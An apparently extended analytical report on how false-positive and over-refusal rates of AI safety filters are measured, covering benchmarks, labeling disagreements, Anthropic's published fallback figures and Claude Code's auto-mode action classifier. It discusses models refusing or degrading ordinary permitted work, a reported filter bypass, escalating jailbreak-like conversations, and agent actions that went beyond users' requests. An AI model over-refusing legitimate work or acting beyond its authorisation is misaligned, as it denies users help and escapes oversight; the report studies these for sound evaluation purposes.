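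Asif and colleagues also tested "safe twins", harmless counterparts of runs in which the simulated user attacks the agent. The results warrant caution because over-refusal on the twins is exactly one percentage point lower than the main rate for all 13 models, a surprisingly regular pattern for separate runs. The rates for Llama-3.3-70B also add up to 107%, with 98% of the twins completed and 9% over-refused. Each run has only one outcome, so either the two rates have different denominators or one of them is wrong.

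Adding turns to a test can also change whether a prompt is harmless. The multi-turn benchmark by Yuan and colleagues has 30 scenarios, such as a magical world or an ethics course, with 20 prompts in each. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused only 3.9% of their separate set of single-turn prompts. In the scenarios, it fully complied with more than 60% of prompts on average, so it fully or partly refused up to 40%.

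However, many of the scenario prompts are safe only within their scenario, which the researchers describe only at the first turn. After that, the model receives the new prompt and at most its own last four replies. By turn 20, it has no information about the scenario unless those replies still reflect it. Some of the model's refusals may therefore have been reasonable given the text it received.

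Long histories can also set off a separate filter. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text, reports refusal rates for four Claude models on about 1,630 items each. Nearly all the refusals came with a notice about restricted cybersecurity content. Claude Opus 5 refused 40.7% of items that required looking back at most 40 turns and 72.6% of those that required looking back further. The two rates were nearly equal for the later models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The benchmark wasn't designed to measure over-refusal, and some of the refusals may have been correct.

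Single-turn tests can be roughly right, at least for harmful tasks. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn refusal rates for eight models. The two rates differ by 6.3 percentage points on average, with the multi-turn rate higher for four models and lower for four. An error of that size is tolerable when a model refuses most harmful tasks, but it is several times larger than a false positive rate of 1% or 2%.

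Some researchers turn single prompts into conversations by inventing earlier exchanges. *TRACE* (2026) adds up to three exchanges before OR-Bench prompts, each moving closer to the sensitive question. Some jailbreaks escalate in the same way, so these conversations are harder to tell from attacks than most real conversations are. The *TRACE* data also includes 2,400 ordinary conversations from WildChat and other collections.

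Single-prompt sets also can't measure whether a user can get help after a refusal. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) continues the conversation after an unhelpful reply. In one condition the user explains the harmless purpose, and in the other the user only pushes back or rephrases. A judge then rates how much each new reply helps with that purpose. XSTest would count one refusal in either case, even if one sentence of explanation were enough to get an answer.

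## Deciding which requests count as harmless

A tester must decide which requests are harmless before counting a filter's false positives. One method is to compare each request with a policy. Another, called ground truth by provenance, is to treat every request from a trusted source as harmless. The choice of method can more than double a filter's measured error rate. Some requests have no single correct label under either method.

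### Reading items or trusting their source

Labeling requests by hand is slow because difficult ones need experts. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, had three cybersecurity experts review 300 real questions from an online security forum. The experts discussed their disagreements, and the final set contains only 150 questions on which all three agreed. A language model can label millions of requests, but its mistakes become errors in the test's labels. If the filter makes the same mistakes, perhaps because its developer trained it on a similar model's labels, the test counts them as correct decisions.

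Labeling requests as harmless based on their source takes almost no work per item, works on any amount of data and avoids the errors a model would make in labeling them. But a trusted source can still contain requests that a policy forbids.

| Source | Reason for treating it as harmless | How the label can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, as in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* | Schools and universities teach the material. | A policy may restrict the subject, such as virology. |
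| Employees' commands, as in Anthropic's test of auto mode | The company trusts its staff. | An agent can take a dangerous step that the employee never asked for. |
| Verified professionals or competition entrants | Someone has checked who they are. | A legitimate person can ask for something the policy forbids. |
| All production traffic | Misuse is rare. | A small share of the traffic is harmful. |

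In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) judged whether prompts were legitimate by their source. All 2,390 prompts came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Because the event was sanctioned, they treated every prompt as legitimate and counted all 291 refusals (12.2%) as mistakes. The refusals include vague answers that avoid usable detail. The models date from 2024, so the rate is out of date.

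The researchers knew where the prompts came from, but the models received only the text. An attacker could claim to be on the defending team as easily as a student could. The models refused 21.8% of prompts with such a statement and 11.6% of those without one. When the researchers reworded the prompts to remove the statements, the first rate fell to 13.7%. A filter that receives only text can't fully match labels that depend on who wrote it. The 12.2% is therefore a fair measure of how often students didn't get the help they asked for, but a poor measure of how well the models judged the text they received.

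### Misuse hidden in a harmless pool

Treating all production traffic as harmless turns every correct flag into an apparent mistake. The size of this error follows from a short formula. Let c be the share of the pool that is harmful, FPR the false positive rate, and TPR the true positive rate, which is the share of harmful items that the filter flags. Flags come from both parts of the pool:

Flag rate = (1 − c) × FPR + c × TPR

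Solving for the false positive rate gives:

FPR = (flag rate − c × TPR) / (1 − c)

Cunningham and colleagues' filter flagged 0.05% of live traffic. Suppose that 0.03% of that traffic was harmful and that the filter caught 90% of the harmful traffic. Correct flags would then make up 0.027% of traffic, which is more than half of all flags, and the false positive rate would be about 0.023%. The table shows the results for other harmful shares, with the same flag rate and a true positive rate of 90%.

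| Harmful share of traffic (c) | False positive rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.050% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 0.041% | 18% |
| 0.03% | 0.023% | 54% |
| 0.05% | 0.005% | 90% |

The tester can ignore contamination only when misuse is rare compared with the flag rate. This would be true of a much stricter filter that flagged 5% of the same traffic, because only about 0.5% of its flags would be correct at c = 0.03%. Contamination matters more when a filter flags fewer harmless items.

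Contamination can even make a better filter look worse. Suppose again that 0.03% of traffic is harmful. Filter A catches half of it and wrongly flags 0.03% of harmless traffic, which gives a flag rate of 0.045%. Filter B catches 95% and wrongly flags 0.02%, but its flag rate is higher, at 0.048%. This may partly explain why Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused more traffic than their earlier cascade, but the two refusal rates aren't enough to tell.

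The formula also shows when the flag rate is an upper bound on the false positive rate:

Flag rate − FPR = c × (TPR − FPR)

The flag rate is higher than the false positive rate as long as the filter flags harmful items more often than harmless ones, and the difference is never larger than c, the share of harmful items in the pool. Most filters meet this condition, but a strict filter that attackers know how to evade may not. If it flags 10% of harmless chemistry questions but only 5% of harmful ones, because attackers use jailbreaks, the flag rate is lower than the false positive rate. The bound applies only to the pool and unit that the tester measured.

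Epidemiologists use the same equation to relate positive test results to actual disease, as in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*. They usually know the test's error rates and want to find the share of people who are ill. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives the solution, which in this report's notation is c = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). A company can't calculate both c and the false positive rate from a single flag rate, so it needs separate evidence about one of them.

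Combining the two labeling methods gives the most direct evidence. The company assumes that unflagged traffic is harmless and has people read a random sample of flagged exchanges. If half of 200 sampled exchanges are harmful, a flag rate of 0.05% implies a false positive rate of about 0.025%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.022% to 0.028%. This calculation doesn't require the TPR. Cunningham and colleagues don't report such a review in their main text.

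### How often readers disagree

Sorting requests by reading them can also put harmful ones in the harmless set, because people and models misjudge some of them. Three language models had voted the prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset safe, but when Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 20 volunteers to judge a sample of them for *ORFuzz*, the volunteers considered about 51% harmful. On average, 53% of the volunteers judged a given OR-Bench prompt harmful, compared with 17% for one of the handwritten safe questions in XSTest.

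If the volunteers were right, the contamination formula limits what each model's false positive rate on the hard subset could be. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of the prompts, so even if it refused every harmful one, it also refused about 82% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 5 refused 23.6%, so its false positive rate could be anywhere from 0% to 48%. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that the older model refused far too much, but it can't show whether the newer one does.

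The volunteers' verdicts can also be wrong. Nearly all of them objected to a question about how to express controversial opinions online without being detected, though a dissident might have good reason to ask it. They split evenly over a question about how to make a convincing replica of a university degree as a prop.

Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

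Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The volunteers' kappa was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If two readers would agree on half of the items by chance, a kappa of 0.55 means they agree on about 78% of them.

Other datasets show similar disagreement. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection for training and testing safety filters. The new labels matched the old ones for 72% of prompts, and the kappa between annotators was again 0.55. The researchers had picked prompts that were difficult for a classifier, so the mismatch across the whole collection is probably smaller. *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced the collection, reports kappas of 0.50 to 0.72 for the three labeling tasks behind its test set. In *CyberDualEval* (2026),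 three annotators rated dual-use cybersecurity items, which could help both attackers and defenders. Pairs of annotators chose the same band of the scale 52.5% of the time and were at most one band apart 86.8% of the time.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement among annotators. Some annotators make operational mistakes, such as judging the prompt when their task is to judge the reply. Some disagree because the policy is ambiguous, for instance about hypothetical scenarios. Others hold different values, for instance about sexual content. Training can reduce the mistakes and a clearer policy can resolve the ambiguity, but someone has to choose whose view counts when values differ.

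Filter developers sometimes blame the labels for their filters' apparent errors. *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes a "substantial share" of its filter's errors to ambiguous or arguably incorrect labels, but gives no number. *CourtGuard* (2026) lists benchmark items labeled "safe" that seem to break a written policy, including a reply that presents cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes. The diabetes example is convincing, but an independent reader should check such cases because developers benefit from this explanation.

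Label errors limit how low a false positive rate a tester can demonstrate. If 1% of the messages labeled harmless are actually harmful, a perfect filter will appear to have a false positive rate of 1%. Confirming a rate near 0.05% would require fewer than about five wrong labels in 10,000. Readers agree more often on ordinary messages than on these difficult prompts, but few labeled sets are likely to be that accurate. For rates this low, the practical choice is to run the filter on ordinary traffic and have people review the messages it flags.

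### Labels that change with the unit

Even readers who made no mistakes would label the same material differently depending on how much of it they judged at once. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examines seven models' replies to 6,000 prompts, 53% of which are labeled "malicious". Only 1,535 of the 41,944 pairs of prompt and reply (3.7%) are harmful, because the models usually answered safely. A filter that flagged exactly the malicious prompts would be entirely correct by the prompt labels, but by the pair labels it would wrongly flag about half of all harmless pairs. Many of the safe replies to malicious prompts were presumably refusals, so the filter would often have blocked requests the model would have declined anyway.

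The label for a pair also depends on which model wrote the reply. At least one model gave a harmful reply to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18. Annotators disagreed about pairs too. In the same sample, one marked 161 pairs as harmful and another marked 103.

A harmless turn can belong to a harmful conversation. In a synthetic session from Alfano and colleagues, a user first asks an agent to check its access to some billing systems and list the data on them, as part of routine "offboarding". Later the user tells the agent to overwrite a ledger so that nobody can recover it. The first request looks like ordinary administration on its own, but in this session it is a step toward destroying records. Such mixtures are common in the researchers' test data, where 79% of labeled chunks are harmless although 45% of sessions contain harm.

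An action that looks harmful can also be part of a harmless task. A bank may hire a penetration tester to look for weaknesses, and the tester may have an agent guess passwords on the bank's servers. Guessing passwords is an attack technique, but the bank wants the work done. If the filter blocks the agent, an evaluation that labels actions would count the block as correct, while one that labels tasks would count it as a false positive.

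Some turns can't be clearly labeled harmless or harmful on their own. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues ended a conversation by asking for another version of "this proof of concept", which is code that demonstrates a weakness. They gave this final request the same label as the question that started the conversation. For benign questions, models complied fully 199 times out of 200 when asked directly, but only 180 times out of 200 after the longer dialogue. Judged by the opening question's label, the other 20 responses withheld legitimate help, but a reader who saw the conversation move step by step toward attack code might consider some of them reasonable.

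An honest user can also ask a question that experts consider dangerous. In one forum question from the same study, a user who said they were testing their own website asked whether Hydra, a password-guessing program, could make login attempts appear to come from many addresses. The experts classified the question as high-risk and concluded that a model should refuse it. The technique gets around a limit on login attempts, and a claim to own the site doesn't prove permission. The request was high-risk even if the user was telling the truth and meant no harm.

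### Anthropic's four categories and its safety margin

Companies have to turn these judgments into rules that a classifier can apply. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories, based largely on how much the requested capability helps attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Creating ransomware, developing malware, moving stolen data | Block every request. |
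| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, attacking passwords | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors. |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin. |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs, reverse engineering malware | Allow. Anthropic describes any blocks as probable false positives within the safety margin. |

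Defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading detection software, so the categories don't correspond neatly to good and bad users. High-risk dual use is part of security professionals' daily work, and Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate cases differ from harmful ones in who is doing the work and under what authorization. Requests rarely include proof of either.

One boundary also depends on other companies' products. Finding a vulnerability counts as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find it, and low-risk if they can. The same request can therefore move to a lower category when a competitor releases a stronger model, even though the filter hasn't changed.

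The safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. Suppose a classifier gives requests a risk score from 0 to 100, and requests that score above 60 are potentially harmful. If the company sets the blocking threshold at 40, the filter still stops a harmful request if someone disguises it and lowers its score from 70 to 50. But the filter also blocks harmless requests that score between 40 and 60.

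Anthropic set a much larger safety margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass the filters and get the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that it would flag more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. The company went further in biology, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

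### Whether a deliberate block is a false positive

A filter may block a request that its designers intended it to block, even though the user wanted help with something harmless. That block is a false positive if judged by the user's purpose, but correct if judged by the policy as the company enforces it.

Engineers have good reasons to measure a classifier's errors against the policy. The classifier has no access to a user's purpose, and retraining it to apply the policy more accurately won't remove blocks that the policy requires. But under this measure, a company could reduce its false positive rate by forbidding more. If it declared all of biology off-limits, every blocked biology question would count as a correct decision, although no student would get more answers. The company also chooses the threshold, so it could describe every block as intended.

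Anthropic uses the term "false positive" in different ways. When explaining the safety margin, it describes false positives as "genuinely benign prompts being blocked", even though it blocks them deliberately. Its biology announcement defines them as cases where classifiers fire on "out-of-scope content". Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design remains in scope, so a blocked question from a vaccine researcher may not count. Its documentation for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block" and reports fewer of them than Fable 5 had at launch. Under that definition, the decrease doesn't show whether penetration testers were blocked less often.

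An invented example shows how far apart the definitions can be. Users with harmless purposes send 10,000 cybersecurity requests:

| Category | Requests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Benign use | 9,000 | 90 |
| Low-risk dual use | 800 | 480 |
| High-risk dual use | 200 | 190 |

Judging requests by the users' purposes gives a false positive rate of 760/10,000, or 7.6%. Counting only requests in the benign category as harmless gives 90/9,000, or 1%, and counting low-risk requests as well gives 570/9,800, or 5.8%. If a company published the blocks in each category, readers could calculate all three rates.

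The breakdown also shows that a narrower safety margin would help these users more than fewer classifier errors would. Halving the classifier's errors on benign requests would lower the rate by purpose only from 7.6% to about 7.2%. Narrowing the safety margin enough to halve the blocks on low-risk requests would lower the rate to 5.2%, but the filter would probably miss more attacks.

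## Rates measured on deployed chat traffic

A company can measure its filter on its own traffic without writing or choosing test prompts. Anthropic has published several such figures since 2025, but they count different things:

| Filter and date | Published figure | What Anthropic counted | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, February 2025 | 0.38 points more refusals | Refused conversations, out of 5,000 | Whether a refusal at any turn counts |
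| Constitutional Classifiers++, December 2025 | 0.05% | Flagged queries, out of one month's queries | The number of queries |
| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Under 5% | Sessions in which a safeguard triggered | Whose sessions, and where a session ends |
| Fable 5's limits on AI development, June 2026 | About 0.03% | Affected "traffic" | Whether traffic means requests, tokens or sessions |
| Fable 5's biology update, August 2026 | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks, relative to the number before | The test traffic |
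| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | About 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session | The starting rate |

### The 0.38-point increase in refusals

The 0.38-point figure is based on 5,000 conversations from Free and Pro users of Claude.ai, so it doesn't represent business customers or developers. Sharma and colleagues don't specify whether they counted a conversation as refused if the system declined any message or only if it declined the last one.

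They show 95% confidence intervals as error bars but don't give the endpoints in the text. An interval for the increase can be estimated, but its width depends on how the researchers compared the two systems. Suppose they generated separate replies for each system, and the model without classifiers refused 1% of conversations. The standard error of the difference would be:

√((0.01 × 0.99 + 0.0138 × 0.9862) / 5,000) = 0.22 percentage points

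The 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.8 points. It includes zero, which fits Anthropic's statement that the increase was not statistically significant.

The interval is much narrower if Sharma and colleagues ran the classifiers on the same replies the unguarded model had produced. The classifiers could then only add refusals, so the increase would be 19 blocks. A count of 19 has a 95% interval of about 11 to 30, or 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues reused replies in a separate test on chemistry questions. If they also did so here, the increase was clearly above zero, and the lack of significance came from treating the two refusal rates as independent.

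The increase also partly reflects how the researchers chose the thresholds. They selected the ones that caught the most jailbreaks while raising the false positive rate on multi-turn WildChat queries by at most 0.5 points, so an increase of 0.38 points on similar traffic is unsurprising.

The average combines subjects with very different rates. In the chemistry test of 1,000 WildChat queries, the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, which is nine times the increase on general traffic. The classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level exam, but only 1.5% of those in the easier MMLU.

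If the filter blocked 3.4% of chemistry conversations, they would have to make up 11% of Claude.ai traffic (0.38/3.4) to account for the whole 0.38-point increase. That seems high, so the filter probably blocked other conversations too. Some may have involved ciphers, because the researchers trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication.

The range of forbidden subjects affects the measured rate too. Sharma and colleagues used the same improved methods to train a version on rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They report that this version had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic, more than four times the 0.38-point increase.

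### The 0.05% flag rate

Cunningham and colleagues ran their newer system in shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries. They define this rate as "the proportion of queries refused", but a filter in shadow deployment flags queries without refusing them. They don't report the number of queries or a confidence interval. Sampling error is probably small for a month of traffic to a popular model, since one million independent queries would produce about 500 flags and a 95% interval of roughly 0.046% to 0.054%.

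The bigger uncertainty is whether users would behave the same way if the filter were active. Someone who gets a refusal may rephrase the question and trigger the filter again, or give up and send fewer messages. In shadow mode, the filter doesn't interrupt the conversation. The traffic probably still included some of these reactions, because Anthropic already used blocking classifiers for chemical and biological misuse on its recent frontier models, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.

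The 0.05% is a flag rate and the earlier 0.38 points is an increase in refusals, but the two figures also have different units, since the first is per query and the second is per conversation. If flags are rare and independent, and a refusal at any turn counts, the two measures are related as follows:

Increase per conversation ≈ n × f × (1 − d)

Here n is the number of queries in a conversation, f is the flag rate per query, and d is the share of flags that fall on requests the model would have declined anyway. If n = 10, f = 0.05% and d = 24%, the increase is 10 × 0.05% × 0.76 = 0.38 percentage points. The same filter could therefore produce both published figures.

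The evidence still supports a modest improvement in the newer filter, because Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 0.073% for a system of the older design is also a share of production queries. But if Sharma and colleagues counted only refusals of the last message, n would be 1, and a filter with a 0.05% flag rate could add at most 0.05 percentage points. The size of the improvement from 0.38 points therefore depends on which refusals Sharma and colleagues counted, which their paper doesn't report.

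### Fable 5's sessions

Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 states that the safeguards trigger "on average, in less than 5% of sessions" and that more than 95% of sessions involve no fallback. These statements are equivalent only if every trigger leads to a fallback. That is the case in Anthropic's apps, but the API blocks the request unless the developer has set up a fallback, so an API session can have a trigger without a fallback.

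Sessions are also harder to define on the API. A chat app shows where a conversation begins and ends, but a developer's program sends each request separately, along with the earlier messages, so someone has to decide which requests belong to the same session.

Anthropic called the fallback figure "early data" and published it on launch day, so the sessions must have taken place before general release. The testers named in the announcement include the payments company Stripe and the trading firm IMC, whose employees probably ask few biology questions. If the data came mostly from companies like these, the rate among the general public could have been higher.

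The session rate looks a hundred times as high as the 0.05% flag rate of Constitutional Classifiers++, but much of that gap may come from the unit. If 5% of sessions have at least one trigger, and each session has 20 independent exchanges, the rate per exchange is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/20) = 0.26%

That is about five times the other system's flag rate. The rest of the gap arises because Fable 5's filters covered far more than weapons of mass destruction, including most requests about biology and chemistry.

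A low trigger rate per session can still mean frequent interruptions for a regular user. Someone with 20 sessions a week and a 5% chance of triggering the safeguards in each has a 64% chance of triggering them at least once that week. This helps explain why the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

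Counting fallbacks also understates how many answers come from the weaker model, because conversations in Anthropic's apps stay on that model until the user switches back. Suppose 100 conversations have 20 exchanges each, and five of the conversations fall back at the 11th exchange. The filter triggers on five of the 2,000 exchanges, or 0.25%. If none of the five users switches back, the weaker model writes 50 of the 2,000 replies, or 2.5%.

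### Limits on AI-development requests

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that didn't cause fallbacks. Without telling the user, it weakened the model's help with developing frontier AI, such as building systems to train large language models. In *10th June 2026*, Willison (2026) quotes the original system card's estimate that the limits would affect "~0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations".

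Goldman reported the 0.03% figure in *Fortune* as a share of traffic. But Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, wrote that the limits affected 0.03% of developers. The original wording doesn't support Ready's version. Suppose 10,000 developers send a million requests, and the limits affect 300 of those requests, or 0.03%. The 300 requests could come from three developers who sent 100 each (0.03% of developers) or from 300 developers who sent one each (3%).

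The estimate for organizations shows how unevenly the burden could fall. Suppose 0.1% of organizations sent all the affected traffic. If they used Fable 5 as much as the average organization, the limits would affect 30% of their traffic. If they used it 30 times as much, the limits would affect 1%. In either case, an AI startup could learn very little about its own risk from the 0.03% average.

The 0.03% was a forecast made before general release, and most of the affected requests may have been ones that Anthropic meant to limit, so it is not a measured false positive rate. It also no longer describes the product, because Anthropic replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback to an Opus model after researchers protested. The system card's revised description of the safeguard gives no estimate. A spokesperson told *Fortune* that users might see more false positives while the company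 refined the classifiers.

A hidden safeguard is also harder to measure from the outside. When Fable 5 falls back visibly, a user can notice the switch and complain. With the original limits, a user who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the safeguard had caused it.

### The August 2026 biology update

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a retrained biology classifier for Fable 5. In the company's tests, the new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across Anthropic's products. According to a footnote, total fallbacks fell by 67% on Claude.ai, 55% on Cowork (an agent for office work), 17% on Claude Code and 7% on the API platform.

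These numbers make it possible to estimate how much of each product's fallbacks came from biology. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% on every product and other fallbacks didn't change, then:

Biology's share before the update = drop in all fallbacks / 0.85

On Claude.ai, for example, biology accounted for 79% of fallbacks (0.67/0.85) before the update. Of every 100 fallbacks, about 12 of the 79 in biology remain after the update, along with all 21 others, so biology's share falls to 36%.

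| Product | Drop in all fallbacks | Biology's share before | Biology's share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% | 36% |
| Cowork | 55% | 65% | 22% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% | 4% |
| API platform | 7% | 8% | 1% |

The assumption that biology fallbacks fell by 85% everywhere is doubtful, because Claude.ai users may ask more everyday health questions than developers do. But the table can be checked without it. Biology fallbacks can't fall by more than 100%, so if other fallbacks didn't change, biology's earlier share of all fallbacks was at least as large as the total percentage drop. That share was therefore between 67% and 100% on Claude.ai. On Claude Code it could have been anywhere from 17% to 100%, so the estimate of 20% depends much more on the 85% assumption.

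The update made a large difference to people who use Fable 5 in a chat app and a small one to most programmers. A company would hide this difference if it published only the combined drop in fallbacks for all products, which would also depend on each product's share of fallbacks. The combined drop would be 61% if 90% of fallbacks occurred on Claude.ai and 10% on the API platform, but 13% if those shares were reversed.

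The percentages also don't show how many fallbacks remain, because Anthropic hasn't published a starting rate for Claude.ai. If 5% of Claude.ai sessions had a fallback at launch, and that share fell by the same 67% as the number of fallbacks, it would now be about 1.7%. But the share could fall by a different percentage, because a session with one biology fallback and one cybersecurity fallback still counts as affected after the biology fallback disappears.

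Anthropic's later *Made with Fable 5.1* states that the newer safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August announcement applied the same figure to all biology-related fallbacks, which also include professional research requests that Fable 5 still passes to an Opus model. If such requests made up 20% of biology fallbacks before the update, and only the other 80% fell by 85%, biology fallbacks would have fallen by 68% overall. Nearly every earlier fallback on Claude.ai would then have had to concern biology to produce the 67% drop in all fallbacks there. The estimates in the table therefore depend on the August wording being accurate.

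### Cybersecurity interventions on newer models

Most fallbacks on Claude Code probably had nothing to do with biology, so changes to the cybersecurity filters matter more there than the biology update. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected the safety classifiers on Claude Opus 5 to intervene roughly 85% less often than those on Fable 5. This forecast compares two models and is separate from the 85% figure for the biology update.

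Part of the difference between the models comes from what Anthropic chose to filter. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, biology and chemistry questions don't cause fallbacks on Opus 5, because Anthropic considers the model less dangerous in those fields. Cybersecurity flags still cause a fallback to Opus 4.8. A biologist who switches from Fable 5 to Opus 5 could therefore see fallbacks drop by much more than 85%, and a penetration tester by much less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that classifier triggers on FrontierBench, a set of test tasks, fell from 42% to 5%. This 88% drop is close to the forecast, but test tasks aren't a sample of users' requests.

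In its announcement of Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that the new cybersecurity safeguards block "60% fewer false positives" and that Claude Code users can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. Interventions also include correct ones, so the two numbers would normally differ. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. If the old policy forbade a request and the new one allows it, the earlier block was a false positive only under the new policy. The 60% reflects both a more accurate classifier and a more permissive policy, and Anthropic doesn't give the effect of each.

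The average number of interventions per session is also a different measure from the share of sessions with an intervention. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sessions have five interventions each and the rest have none. If an update cuts the five to two, the average falls by 60%, but the share of interrupted sessions stays at 2%. If the update instead removes all interventions from 12 of the 20 sessions, the average also falls by 60%, but the share drops to 0.8%. The second change would let more people finish a session without interruption.

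If both forecasts concerned the same traffic, then for every 100 interventions on Fable 5 there would be 40 on Fable 5.1 and 15 on Opus 5, so interventions would be about 2.7 times as frequent on Fable 5.1 as on Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes the model's safeguards as more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, which supports the direction of this comparison but not the exact ratio.

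### Rates per user and per message

None of these figures shows how interruptions are distributed among users. If 5% of sessions have a fallback, every user could lose one session in 20, or one user in 20 could lose all of them. A company could publish its fallback rates both per user and per message, as OpenAI did in October 2025 for signs of mental distress in ChatGPT conversations. Readers could then estimate how concentrated the fallbacks are:

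Affected messages per affected user = average messages per user × (share of messages / share of users)

OpenAI reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. If the average user sent 20 messages a week, affected users would average about three such messages each. The same calculation for a filter would show whether it interrupts many people once or a few people repeatedly.

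### Missing labels, users and questions

A traffic log records what the filter did, but not whether the decision was right. Anthropic hasn't published what share of Fable 5's fallbacks were mistaken, and measuring it would require people to review flagged messages. Even a reviewer who reads the whole conversation may not be able to tell a vaccine researcher from someone pretending to be one.

Privacy rules can limit such reviews. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic required customers to let it keep their traffic for 30 days, partly to identify and reduce false positives. Some business customers can use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic retaining their data. If Anthropic's reviewers can read only retained traffic, their error estimates may not apply to these businesses.

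The log also leaves out people who stopped using the product. Suppose a model has 100,000 sessions a week, of which 1,000 belong to biologists. The filter interrupts half of the biologists' sessions and 1% of the others, so the overall rate is 1.49%. If half of the biologists leave and their sessions drop to 500, the overall rate falls by about a sixth, to 1.25%, even though the filter hasn't changed.

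Users who stay may stop asking certain questions. If all the biologists in the example stayed but took their biology questions elsewhere, their sessions might be interrupted as rarely as everyone else's, and the overall rate would be 1%. Some might instead choose an Opus model from the start to avoid the switch, so their sessions wouldn't appear in Fable's figures.

A shadow deployment reduces this problem because users can't react to a filter that doesn't act. A company could also run an experiment in which the filter acts for one randomly chosen group of users and only records its decisions for another. Comparing the groups would show how many people leave or change their questions because of the filter. But the filter wouldn't stop harmful requests from the second group, which would be hard to justify if the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

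These reactions can make an improved filter look worse. Suppose half of the biologists have left and the overall rate is 1.25%. The company then retrains the filter so that it interrupts only 10% of biologists' sessions instead of 50%. Biologists hear about the change and now account for 5,000 sessions a week. The filter interrupts 500 of these and 990 of the other 99,000, so the overall rate rises to 1.43%, even though each biologist's session is one-fifth as likely to be interrupted as before.

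## Filters on the actions of coding agents

Filters for coding agents evaluate commands instead of chat messages, and Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a research preview on March 24, and it has since become the default for most interactive sessions. Before auto mode, users had to approve most commands by hand or turn off the permission checks.

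### Which actions the classifier reviews

Many actions never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code goes through these steps in order, and the first one that applies decides:

1. The user's own rules can allow an action, deny it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as a rule that allows every Python command.
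2. Actions that only read data run without review, and so do edits to files in the working directory, with a few exceptions such as protected files.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.

Edits in the project skip the classifier because users can review them later through version control, but these edits can still do damage. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests for operations work that deliberately left the permitted scope unclear. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 (36.8%) were file edits that the classifier never reviewed. Some of these edits had the same effect as a shell command that the classifier would have reviewed.

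The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-token answer, yes or no, and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Measure | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
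| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If nearly all of the 10,000 calls were harmless, the first stage flagged about 850 of them and the second cleared all but 40. The second stage also clears some dangerous actions, which raises the miss rates. The 17% miss rate is about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

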